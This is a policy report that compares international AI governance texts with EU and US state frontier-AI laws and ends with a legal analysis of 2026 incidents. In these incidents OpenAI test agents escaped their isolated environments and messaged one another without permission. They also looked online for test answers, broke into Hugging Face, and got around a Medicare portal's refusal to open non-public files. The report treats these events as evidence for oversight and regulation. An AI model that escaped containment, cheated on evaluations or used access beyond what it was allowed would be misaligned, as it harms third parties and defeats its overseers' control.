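Companies could answer the same questions very differently, as the 2025 reports of two frontier developers show. OpenAI mostly answered in its own words in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), with links for detail. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists mainly of references to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices.

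| Subject of the question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Using incident reports to identify risks | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with vulnerabilities, incidents and new risks | Assigns each known risk to an owner and tracks it; uses automated filters, human reviewers and investigators | Refers to the Hub |
| Keeping records of the response to incidents | Yes, for "significant" ones, including causes and corrective actions | Refers to the Hub |
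| Telling others about incidents | Yes, "when appropriate": customers, partners, researchers, sometimes the public, and regulators where the law requires it | Refers to the Hub, and mentions an information-sharing agreement within an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum |

OpenAI reports monitoring its systems with classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless), fixed rules, and both manual and automated analysis. After deployment, it also evaluates models using user feedback and performance data. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, it reports "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior" in real time. This last answer would interest the hospital most, but it omits what the monitoring looks for, how often it misses something and who can stop an agent.

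OpenAI was much more precise about testing before release than about monitoring afterwards. It reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, had worked on GPT-4o. It gave no comparable figures for monitoring, and did not say how many incidents there were in the past year, what it counts as a significant one or how soon it would tell a customer. It did report an independent security audit at least once a year, and it linked to published accounts of influence operations that it had disrupted. Those accounts are probably the most useful evidence of its monitoring, because they describe particular cases.

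OpenAI also used the questionnaire to describe its own thresholds. A model that scores "High" on capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. Answers to the questionnaire can therefore include commitments that go further than the Code, but OpenAI's come from its own policy, which it can change without asking the G7 or the OECD.

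Anthropic's approach lets a company keep just one account of its practices up to date. But it causes a problem for readers of the report, because the Hub changes after the report is published. Anthropic last updated the Hub's page on voluntary commitments on 23 July 2026. Some section titles no longer match those in the 2025 report, and a reader who follows a reference now finds text written more than a year after the report's answer.

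In the July 2026 version, the section on post-deployment monitoring explains that Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and its detection methods, including classifiers, in response to how people use its models. It also lists channels for reporting problems:

- a form for reporting security weaknesses
- payments for outsiders who find certain flaws
- an email address for safety concerns
- several internal channels for employees, one of them anonymous

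This is useful to someone who has found a problem. However, the section does not explain how Anthropic records its response to an incident, although the 2025 report refers readers to it for that information. An earlier version may have covered this.

Anthropic makes more definite commitments elsewhere on the page. Every three to six months it publishes reports on the risks of its systems, which independent outsiders review. It also has a document on how it assesses severe risks and responds to safety incidents, written to comply with California law and other regulation. For readers interested in incidents, that document is a better starting point than the Hiroshima report.

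The hospital therefore could not tell from either company's 2025 report how quickly it would learn of a weakness in its model, partly because the questionnaire did not ask for response times. The question on vulnerabilities and incidents also appears in both published reports in a shorter form that does not mention misuse or the period after deployment. Both companies filed again under the new version of the questionnaire, and the OECD published those reports on 2 October 2026.

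### What the OECD learned from the first round

In the OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), Perset and Fialho Esposito compared 20 submissions across the questionnaire's seven subjects and described their results as preliminary. Because the organisations describe their own practices, the comparison can show which practices they mention but not how well those practices work.

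When the OECD (2025) announced the results, it said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It also said many had "increasingly sophisticated" ways of evaluating and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand a model's behaviour. Both claims are plausible, but the submissions are weak evidence for them. There was no earlier round for comparison, and companies that volunteer to describe their safety work are probably among those most satisfied with it.

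According to *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post on the first 19 reports, every participant reported several layers of protection, including real-time monitoring. Large companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole, and smaller organisations on risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published information about their models' limits and risks, while those that sell to other businesses often gave it only to their clients. The hospital in the example might therefore receive a warning about prompt injection that its patients never see.

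Participants also valued filling in the form because it helped them coordinate departments and clarify who was responsible for what. This may be the framework's best-supported benefit, since participants can judge it from their own experience. But they did not agree on what the form was for. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, some companies were unsure whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy, and whether to answer as developers or deployers.

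### The Brookings study of comparability and verification

The most thorough outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation. The researchers read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for AI companies or belonged to civil-society groups. Unlike earlier researchers, they sought out organisations that had not submitted a report.

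The survey is the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative of people who work with AI. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness is probably lower among ordinary deployers, such as hospitals.

Their reading of the reports gives firmer evidence on whether the reports can be compared. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A customer comparing two suppliers' monitoring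 might therefore find a general policy in one report and a description of a single product in the other.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that several large developers gave few details, though they were among the companies best able to give them. These developers linked to their own policies and documents but remained vague about how these worked in practice. Anthropic's 2025 report fits this description well. The researchers acknowledged that a company facing many reporting schemes has good reason to keep its information in one place, but they found that heavy linking makes it hard to compare companies or follow changes over time.

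The study found most answers general and hard to verify. Organisations rarely gave error rates or test results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. The researchers attribute this partly to the questions, many of which had the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a short description. The question about using incident reports to identify risks allowed only yes or no. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered yes, but their answers don't show how many reports they had used.

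The proposed remedies are mostly modest. Reports should state which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and what the audit found. Companies should separate current practices from plans and explain who is responsible for risks at each stage, including monitoring after deployment. The researchers also suggest updating reports after a major incident, a large jump in capability or a new kind of deployment, instead of on a fixed cycle. This would help the hospital, because the September leak would lead to a new report that autumn instead of the following spring.

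Demanding too much could reduce participation. Small firms may lack the staff to answer detailed questions, and companies may stay away if a report exposes them to unfavourable comparisons. Bogen and colleagues take this risk seriously, and they describe an earlier University of Tokyo study of 11 participants that found objections to ranking or scoring the reports. Even with the existing form, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop it submitted a report.

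Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The authors say that donations did not influence their findings. Their criticism of large developers makes this believable, but the ties are still relevant to the study's generally favourable view of voluntary reporting.

### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

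The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. Deployers could report under the first version, and six wrote mainly from that point of view, but they had to work out for themselves which questions applied. The new form also covers AI agents.

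The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also makes answers more structured. Respondents state their role, can answer many questions by ticking boxes, and can name the tools and measures they use from an OECD catalogue. This should make reports easier to compare, as participants and the Brookings researchers had wanted. But companies with very different practices can still give the same answer. One that reads a few dozen conversations every quarter and one that screens every request could both truthfully tick a box for monitoring. Naming a tool would help readers tell them apart only if the company also explained how it used the tool.

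By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 45 organisations, at least 15 of which reported in both years. French organisations submitted ten of the 2026 reports, after none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. One came from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. This suggests that the framework is reaching organisations that use AI in public services as well as those that build it.

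More than 50 organisations had pledged by late May to complete the new form. They included the French developer Mistral AI, the Japanese technology group SoftBank and the German retailer Zalando, but none of these three had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. The large American developers Meta and xAI do not appear by name in either year. The list has no Chinese organisations. Bogen and colleagues describe eligibility rules that require an organisation to come from a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or from a place that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China is in none of these groups, so a Chinese developer could endorse the Code but not file a report.

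The OECD promises in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis, which it appears not to have published yet. In that analysis, the OECD will be able to compare two years of reports from the same companies for the first time, although some answers will be hard to match because the questionnaire has changed. It could check, for example, whether companies that reported planning a monitoring system in 2025 were running it a year later.

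Under version 2.0, the OECD still publishes reports without checking their content, and each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its own report. Participants may be recognised under a Hiroshima brand, but the OECD warns that this does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the Code. If the hospital saw the brand on the company's website, it could conclude that the company had taken part in the reporting scheme, but it would still have to ask for the monitoring records.

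## Which frontier safety duties do the three texts contain, and which are missing?

Since the G7 adopted the Hiroshima Code in October 2023, the EU and three American states have passed binding laws on the most capable models. These laws contain thresholds, deadlines and fines, which the Code lacks. They show what some lawmakers now expect of frontier developers, so the Convention, the Recommendation and the Code can be compared against them. The comparison is rough because two of the four laws only take effect in January 2027. The three international texts also had other aims, so a missing duty is not always a defect.

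### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on credit scoring and other high-risk uses. These are separate from its rules on general-purpose models, which are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". The main test is whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission can change the criteria as the technology develops, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

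The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the main duties. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, marketing or use, so this work continues after release. They must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, gaining access to a model and recalling it.

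Much of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

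According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, before putting the model on the market. After release, the signatory must actively look for serious incidents as well as wait for complaints. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the places to look. Users and companies that build on the model must also have a clear way to report problems.

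The signatory must send the authorities a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. The deadline is 2 days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and 5 days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

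The EU's treatment of internal deployment is less clear. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Recital 97 of the Act makes an exception for some purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. Recitals help readers interpret a law but create no duties, so if only a company's own engineers use an unreleased model, the company could still argue that it has not placed the model on the market.

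### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier safety legislation and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any further training by the developer, so a model can exceed the threshold after release. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

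SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of unreleased model weights. Companies, not California, set the thresholds, but once a company has published its thresholds, it must follow them or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

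When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Developers of frontier models, large or not, have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law's definition covers four events:

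- someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

This definition is narrow. A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt, although the EU's five-day rule would probably apply. The hospital in the earlier example would also get little help, because its leaked appointment list injured nobody. Customers might not learn of even a reportable incident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised, combined figures, starting in 2027.

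New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law, and similar duties on frameworks and internal use. The main difference after release is that New York requires faster reporting. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so they cannot wait for an investigation to end. A second violation can cost up to $3 million.

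Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the 72-hour deadline from the start and requires a framework from 1 January 2028. From that date, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* found no such duty in California or New York.

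The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. It must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. This is useful, but it doesn't test the model, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass by following them.

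### The duties to look for

Together, the four laws provide one test of which models to cover and eight duties:

- **Trigger:** all four use computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do.
- **Evaluation before release and again afterwards:** the EU is clearest here. The states require summaries of risk assessments at release and after a substantial modification, but do not expressly require new tests of an unchanged model.
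- **Safeguards tied to the level of risk:** the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the states require them to follow safeguards that they have largely designed themselves.
- **Monitoring after deployment:** EU signatories must search for incidents. The states require a framework that covers how the company identifies them.
- **Incident reports within a fixed time:** the period is 2 to 15 days under the EU's Code, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.
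- **Security of model weights:** all four cover this in some form.
- **Coverage of internal deployment:** the states are explicit, while the EU relies partly on Recital 97.
- **Outside audit:** only Illinois requires one, although all three states ask how developers use third parties to assess risks.
- **Restriction or withdrawal of a model:** only the EU gives a public authority this power.

New York and Illinois took much of their wording from California, so agreement among the three laws is weaker evidence of a wider consensus than if each had been written separately. Audit and withdrawal are the least established items because each comes from only one law. Internal deployment has broader support.

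### The three texts against the yardstick

The table below grades the texts of the three instruments, not compliance with them. "Required of states" means a Party to the Convention must have measures on the subject once the treaty is in force. "Recommended" means a voluntary text expressly includes the duty or something very close to it. A duty is "implied" if a reasonable reader could derive it from a broader provision, and "absent" if they could not. No duty is graded "required of developers", because none of the three instruments binds companies directly.

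| Frontier rule | Council of Europe Convention | UNESCO Recommendation | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or compute trigger | Absent: Article 1(2) depends on likely harm | Absent: paragraph 26 depends on aim and context | Implied: introduction, limited to the "most advanced" systems |
| Evaluation before and after release | Required of states: Article 16(2)(d) and (g) | Recommended: paragraphs 50 and 57 | Recommended: Action 1 |
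| Safeguards tied to risk level | Required of states: Articles 1(2) and 16(1) | Implied: paragraphs 26 and 50 | Recommended: introduction and Action 5 |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required of states: Article 16(2)(e) | Recommended: paragraphs 52 and 53 | Recommended: Action 2 |
| Incident reports within a fixed time | Absent: Article 16(2)(f) and (3) cover records and responses | Absent: paragraph 55 covers investigation and redress | Absent: Action 4 covers reporting but has no deadline |
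| Security of model weights | Implied: Article 12 | Implied: paragraph 27 | Recommended: Action 6 |
| Coverage of internal deployment | Implied: Article 3(1)(b) and (3) | Implied: paragraph 2 | Implied: Action 1 |
| Outside audit | Implied: Article 8 | Recommended: paragraphs 43 and 53 | Implied: Action 1 |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Implied: Article 16(3) and (4) | Recommended: paragraph 57 | Implied: introduction and Action 2 |

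The three texts are strongest on evaluation and monitoring, which the Convention requires and the two voluntary texts recommend. The biggest gap is incident deadlines, which none of them sets. The Code covers more of the subjects in frontier legislation than the Convention does, especially the security of model weights, but it is also the easiest of the three to ignore.

### Where the grades are open to dispute

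The three "required of states" grades are right because a Party with no measures at all on testing or monitoring would breach the treaty. But Article 16 calls for testing only "where appropriate" and lets each Party decide what to test for. A Party may also rely on existing law or, for private companies, choose other measures altogether. A government might therefore fulfil the article with bias tests for recruitment software and never check whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

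A chemical attack aided by AI would in principle fall within the Convention, because it violates the right to life. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the drafters referred to the whole lifecycle of AI systems partly to cover future risks. The drafters also knew about the debate on frontier models. Their report lists the Hiroshima Code among the documents they took into account, and names the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as an inspiration. So the treaty probably omits model weights and dangerous capabilities because the drafters chose to focus on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

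The Code would earn "recommended" for incident reporting if the duty had no deadline, since the heading of Action 4 calls for "reporting of incidents" among developers, governments and others. The deadline matters because a report should reach others in time for them to act. If a model has helped attackers break into a water company, a warning within three days may let other water companies protect themselves, while one in next year's transparency report will not. Reports with a deadline also need a designated recipient. California, New York and Illinois each name an office, and the EU has the AI Office, but the G7 named none.

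The table's entries on model weights depend on what "security" means. Article 12 of the Convention, on reliability, and paragraph 27 of the Recommendation, on safety and security, both cover a hacker who alters a hospital's appointment system. They can also be stretched to cover the theft of weights from the company that built the model. But a thief would run the stolen copy elsewhere, and the hospital's system would keep working. An assessor examining that system would have little reason to ask how the developer protects its weights, so neither text is rated higher than "implied".

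The Code's action on weights is in some ways broader than the state laws. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the company protects *unreleased* weights, whereas Action 6 covers the weights of advanced systems generally, along with algorithms, servers and datasets. A much larger difference is that California can fine a large developer for ignoring the security measures in its own framework, but not for ignoring Action 6.

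Internal deployment is the hardest row to grade. The Recommendation's definition of the life cycle includes use by anyone, and the Code's Action 1 applies throughout development, so neither text excludes use by a developer's own staff. The Convention's research exemption makes its coverage of internal use less certain. The American laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deal with internal use separately. A Californian developer therefore cannot escape the duty to report on internal use by arguing that it has not deployed the model. However, SB 53 requires its framework to cover risk reviews before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company and does not define that word, so the developer can still argue that its use is not extensive.

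The audit row mixes two kinds of checking. The Code recommends "independent external testing", in which outsiders examine what the model does. An Illinois-style audit examines whether the company has done what it promised. A model could pass outside tests while the company ignores its own rules on who may use it, so the Code gets "implied". The Recommendation gets the higher grade because paragraph 43 expressly mentions audits. The Convention's explanatory report mentions audits only as one example of oversight, and Article 26 lets each Party decide whether its supervisory bodies can audit developers.

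Article 16(4) of the Convention requires Parties to consider banning particular *uses* of AI. This is a real duty, so restriction and withdrawal could also be graded more favourably, as "required of states". But Parties need not impose a ban, and the duty concerns uses, whereas the EU's power of recall concerns the model. Paragraph 57 of the Recommendation likewise deals with systems that public authorities use or plan to use. If a ministry stopped using a dangerous model on this advice, the developer could continue selling it to everyone else.

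The three state laws do not close this gap. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but this is a form of registration that lists company addresses, owners and contacts. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which would be a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Even the EU's power has a practical limit, because the Commission cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are already public.

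### What a model can do, and where people use it

The most important difference is that the Convention and the Recommendation lack a trigger based on the model itself, which explains several of the other differences. Frontier laws place duties on the company that trained a model, based on how much computation went into it and what it might enable someone to do. The Convention and the Recommendation focus instead on people in a particular situation, such as a claimant waiting for money or a caller waiting for an ambulance. Under these two texts, the computing power behind a system matters only if it changes what happens to those people.

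The Convention and SB 53 also differ in the risks they address. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention's drafters had in mind dangers such as discrimination, the undermining of democratic processes, harm to dignity and autonomy, and repression by states. Their examples of AI uses include credit decisions, recruitment, policing and asylum. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control. Discrimination could seriously harm thousands of people and still fall outside that definition.

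For example, the imaginary company used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its model for writing software and had revenue of $2 billion last year, so the EU and all three states would treat the model as a frontier model. The welfare agency uses it to rank 200,000 benefit claims. The company's own security team uses it to search copies of hospital software for weaknesses, on machines that outsiders cannot reach.

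At the welfare agency, the Convention's duties on risk, monitoring and remedies would apply in full if the state were a Party, and the frontier laws would add little. SB 53 requires the company to publish the model's intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic risks, but it places no duties on the agency. If the model put 3,000 families at the bottom of the list because they wrote through interpreters, and some lost their homes, the company would not have to report this as a critical safety incident.

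In the company's security laboratory, by contrast, SB 53 imposes more specific duties than the Convention. A Party to the Convention could reasonably decide that the work needed little attention, because no claimant or patient is affected yet, the user is a private company, and the company would invoke the research exemption. SB 53 requires the company's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk. If the model deceived the security team to avoid monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it, even if nobody had been harmed.

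If the welfare office used a much smaller model, trained with a thousandth of the computation, the frontier laws would no longer apply. The Convention would apply as before, because the families would wait just as long. This is a good reason for the Convention not to set a compute threshold, which would have excluded many of the systems that now cause ordinary harm.

The context-based approach does not adequately cover deliberate misuse. An impact assessment relies on somebody to describe the intended use and the people it will affect. A welfare agency can do that, but a criminal who wants to attack a hospital will not. Only the developer can examine this danger in advance, by testing what the model could do for anyone who gained access to it. UNESCO's assessment form includes questions for buyers about possible misuse, but a buyer considers its own system and has little influence over the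 developer's other customers.

Computing power is a crude substitute for capability. A better training method can make a smaller model more dangerous than a larger one, and SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The Code's phrase "most advanced" doesn't need such revision, because the systems it covers change as the technology improves. But a developer whose model is good but not the best could deny that the phrase applies to it, which would be harder to do with a numerical threshold.

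The EU partly combines the two approaches. Systemic risk, as defined for the European Union's *Article 55*, must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", but the harms include damage to fundamental rights, and a model's reach also counts. Widespread discrimination by a very capable model could therefore qualify under the EU's rule, though not under California's. The 3,000 families would still have trouble using this rule. The company would have to show the AI Office how it handles risks that spread "at scale", but its tests might never reveal a fault in one agency's queue, because the fault depends on the agency's instructions and on letters that only the agency can read.

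## How would the three texts apply to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government statistics portal and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of all the stages of an AI system's life, the three texts cover a developer's own testing least clearly. The Convention was not in force for anyone at the time, so applying it to the break-ins is hypothetical. A conclusion about these cases is *clear from the text*, *arguable* if a competent lawyer could defend the opposite, or *unsupported* if the text gives no real basis for it.

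### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers without some of the safeguards in its commercial products, so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, contacted one another without permission and went online to look for answers to their test questions. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, they broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July and obtained login details and some private data.

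A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of this, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company, which had announced the intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced an alert on 27 June to the tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The company closed the routes to the internet that it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were online again by the next day.

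### A test that was supposed to stay inside

The prototype had not been deployed, even internally. Outsiders could not use it, and inside OpenAI it was solving test problems, not doing the company's work. Under Article 3(3) of the Convention, it was a system not yet made available for use, so the analysis starts with the research exemption.

It is less clear whether the exemption covered GPT-5.6 Sol. If customers could already use the model in July, OpenAI would have had to argue that the version under test, which had fewer safeguards and different instructions, was a separate system that nobody outside the company could use. It could make that argument because the Convention refers to AI systems, not the models inside them. But it would be strange if a developer could bring a product back under the exemption by removing its safeguards.

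The exemption does not cover testing with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These evaluations were clearly testing, so the dispute would be over whether they had that potential. OpenAI could say that it had designed the tests to stay inside its own network, and that if every test that might go wrong counted, little work on powerful models would remain exempt. However, testing can lose the exemption even if nobody intended harm and none occurred. By 7 July OpenAI also knew that agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure. It could reply that it believed it had fixed the problem, and that the managers responsible did not yet understand how the agents were communicating.

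Even a test that reaches outsiders is exempt unless it could affect their rights. Breaking into a company's servers does not automatically interfere with anyone's human rights, but the agents used some Hugging Face users' login details. Privacy is therefore the best basis for applying the exception. The Convention would arguably have covered the tests from 7 July, and this is the better reading. The argument is weaker for the training runs in early May, because OpenAI had less reason to expect an escape.

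The evidence of what OpenAI knew in May and June comes mainly from its own documents, although OpenAI is fairly frank in them about the missed warnings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis in August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

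### Which state would have been responsible

If the United States had ratified the Convention, it would have had to address the risks from OpenAI's tests once the exception applied, because OpenAI is an American company. The escape alone would not have put the United States in breach, because the treaty requires governments to address risks from private companies, not to prevent every incident.

It is debatable whether existing American law would have satisfied the Convention. The United States could have chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies and pointed to its computer crime laws and California's rules for frontier developers. A critic could answer that punishing intruders does little to make a company isolate its tests properly, and that California lets developers write their own safety frameworks.

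The EU's declaration covers selling, supplying and using AI systems in the EU, so an American company's test on its own research computers does not fit well within it. The claim that the EU would have owed a duty over Hugging Face is therefore unsupported, unless some of the testing took place in Europe.

### What the Code and the Recommendation add

The Hiroshima Code fits the Hugging Face case better than the Convention does, because it addresses developers directly and covers development. Under Action 1, developers should test for offensive cyber capabilities, as OpenAI was doing, and should do so in "secure environments". The G7 did not define a secure environment. OpenAI calls its environment secure and says the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

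OpenAI may have met the standard in early May if "secure" means that the developer took reasonable care, but not if it means that the test stays contained. By July it had seen its controls fail more than once, so it arguably no longer followed this part of the Code under either meaning, although the Code doesn't give anyone the job of deciding.

Action 2, on monitoring, applies "after deployment", so it clearly did not cover the prototype, even though monitoring might have been the most helpful safeguard. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they covered only many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, not these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One could derive a duty to monitor tests from Action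 1, which covers development, but this is debatable because the G7 did not mention such a duty.

The UNESCO Recommendation clearly covers both the May training runs and the July tests, because it has no research exemption and its definition of the AI system life cycle starts with research. It also has a clear rule against blaming an AI system alone, and OpenAI did not try to do so. But it sets no standard for isolating a test, so its text does not support the claim that it required OpenAI to stop on 27 June.

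### The June break-in at the Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. It tried to get data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates this to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

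The damage was small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal does not hold individuals' private data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

This model was also unreleased, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It was doing a task on real websites that a customer might give a finished product, but the answer was needed only to evaluate the model. It is therefore better to treat the model as a system still in research, but one could argue that an agent operating on the public internet is already in real use, whatever its developer calls the exercise.

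The exception for risky testing applies differently here. OpenAI could hardly claim that it had designed this test to stay within a closed environment, because the agent's task was to find information online. But the rights at stake are harder to identify. The agent could not have interfered with anyone's privacy through the portal alone, because there was no personal data to read. The method of testing as a whole had more potential to interfere with privacy. The same agent had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and a model with reduced safeguards that tries to get around refusals may next seek data from a hospital.

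The wider view is more sensible, because OpenAI could not know in advance which websites its agent would choose. The Convention would therefore arguably have covered the test, though the argument is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. A claim that the agent threatened Australian democracy or the rule of law by reading health statistics would be unsupported. The exemption could thus protect a test that broke into a government's computer, because the exception to it depends on harm to rights, democracy or the rule of law, not on unauthorised access.

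### What Australia could have expected from the Convention

Australia took part in the Convention's negotiations as an observer, according to the Council of Europe, but the Dutch Treaty Database did not list it as a signatory in October 2026. It therefore had no obligations or rights under the Convention. Australia can still sign without an invitation because it helped draft the treaty.

If the treaty had been in force for both countries, the main duty would again have fallen on the United States, as the developer's home country. The text is clear that the duties on public authorities that use AI would not have applied to Services Australia, because it was not using the agent. Australia would arguably have owed some duty to people there whom a foreign company's tests might affect, which it could have met, for example, by giving a supervisory body the power to receive reports about such tests.

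Article 25(2), on exchanging information between Parties, would have been more useful to Australia. If the US government had learned of the break-in, Australia would have had a good argument that the US should share the information, even if the test was exempt research. But the article places no duty on companies, so the claim that the Convention required OpenAI to notify Services Australia is unsupported.

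### How long Australia waited

OpenAI's security team reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face affair and had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases differ sharply in how quickly OpenAI told the organisation it had harmed.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
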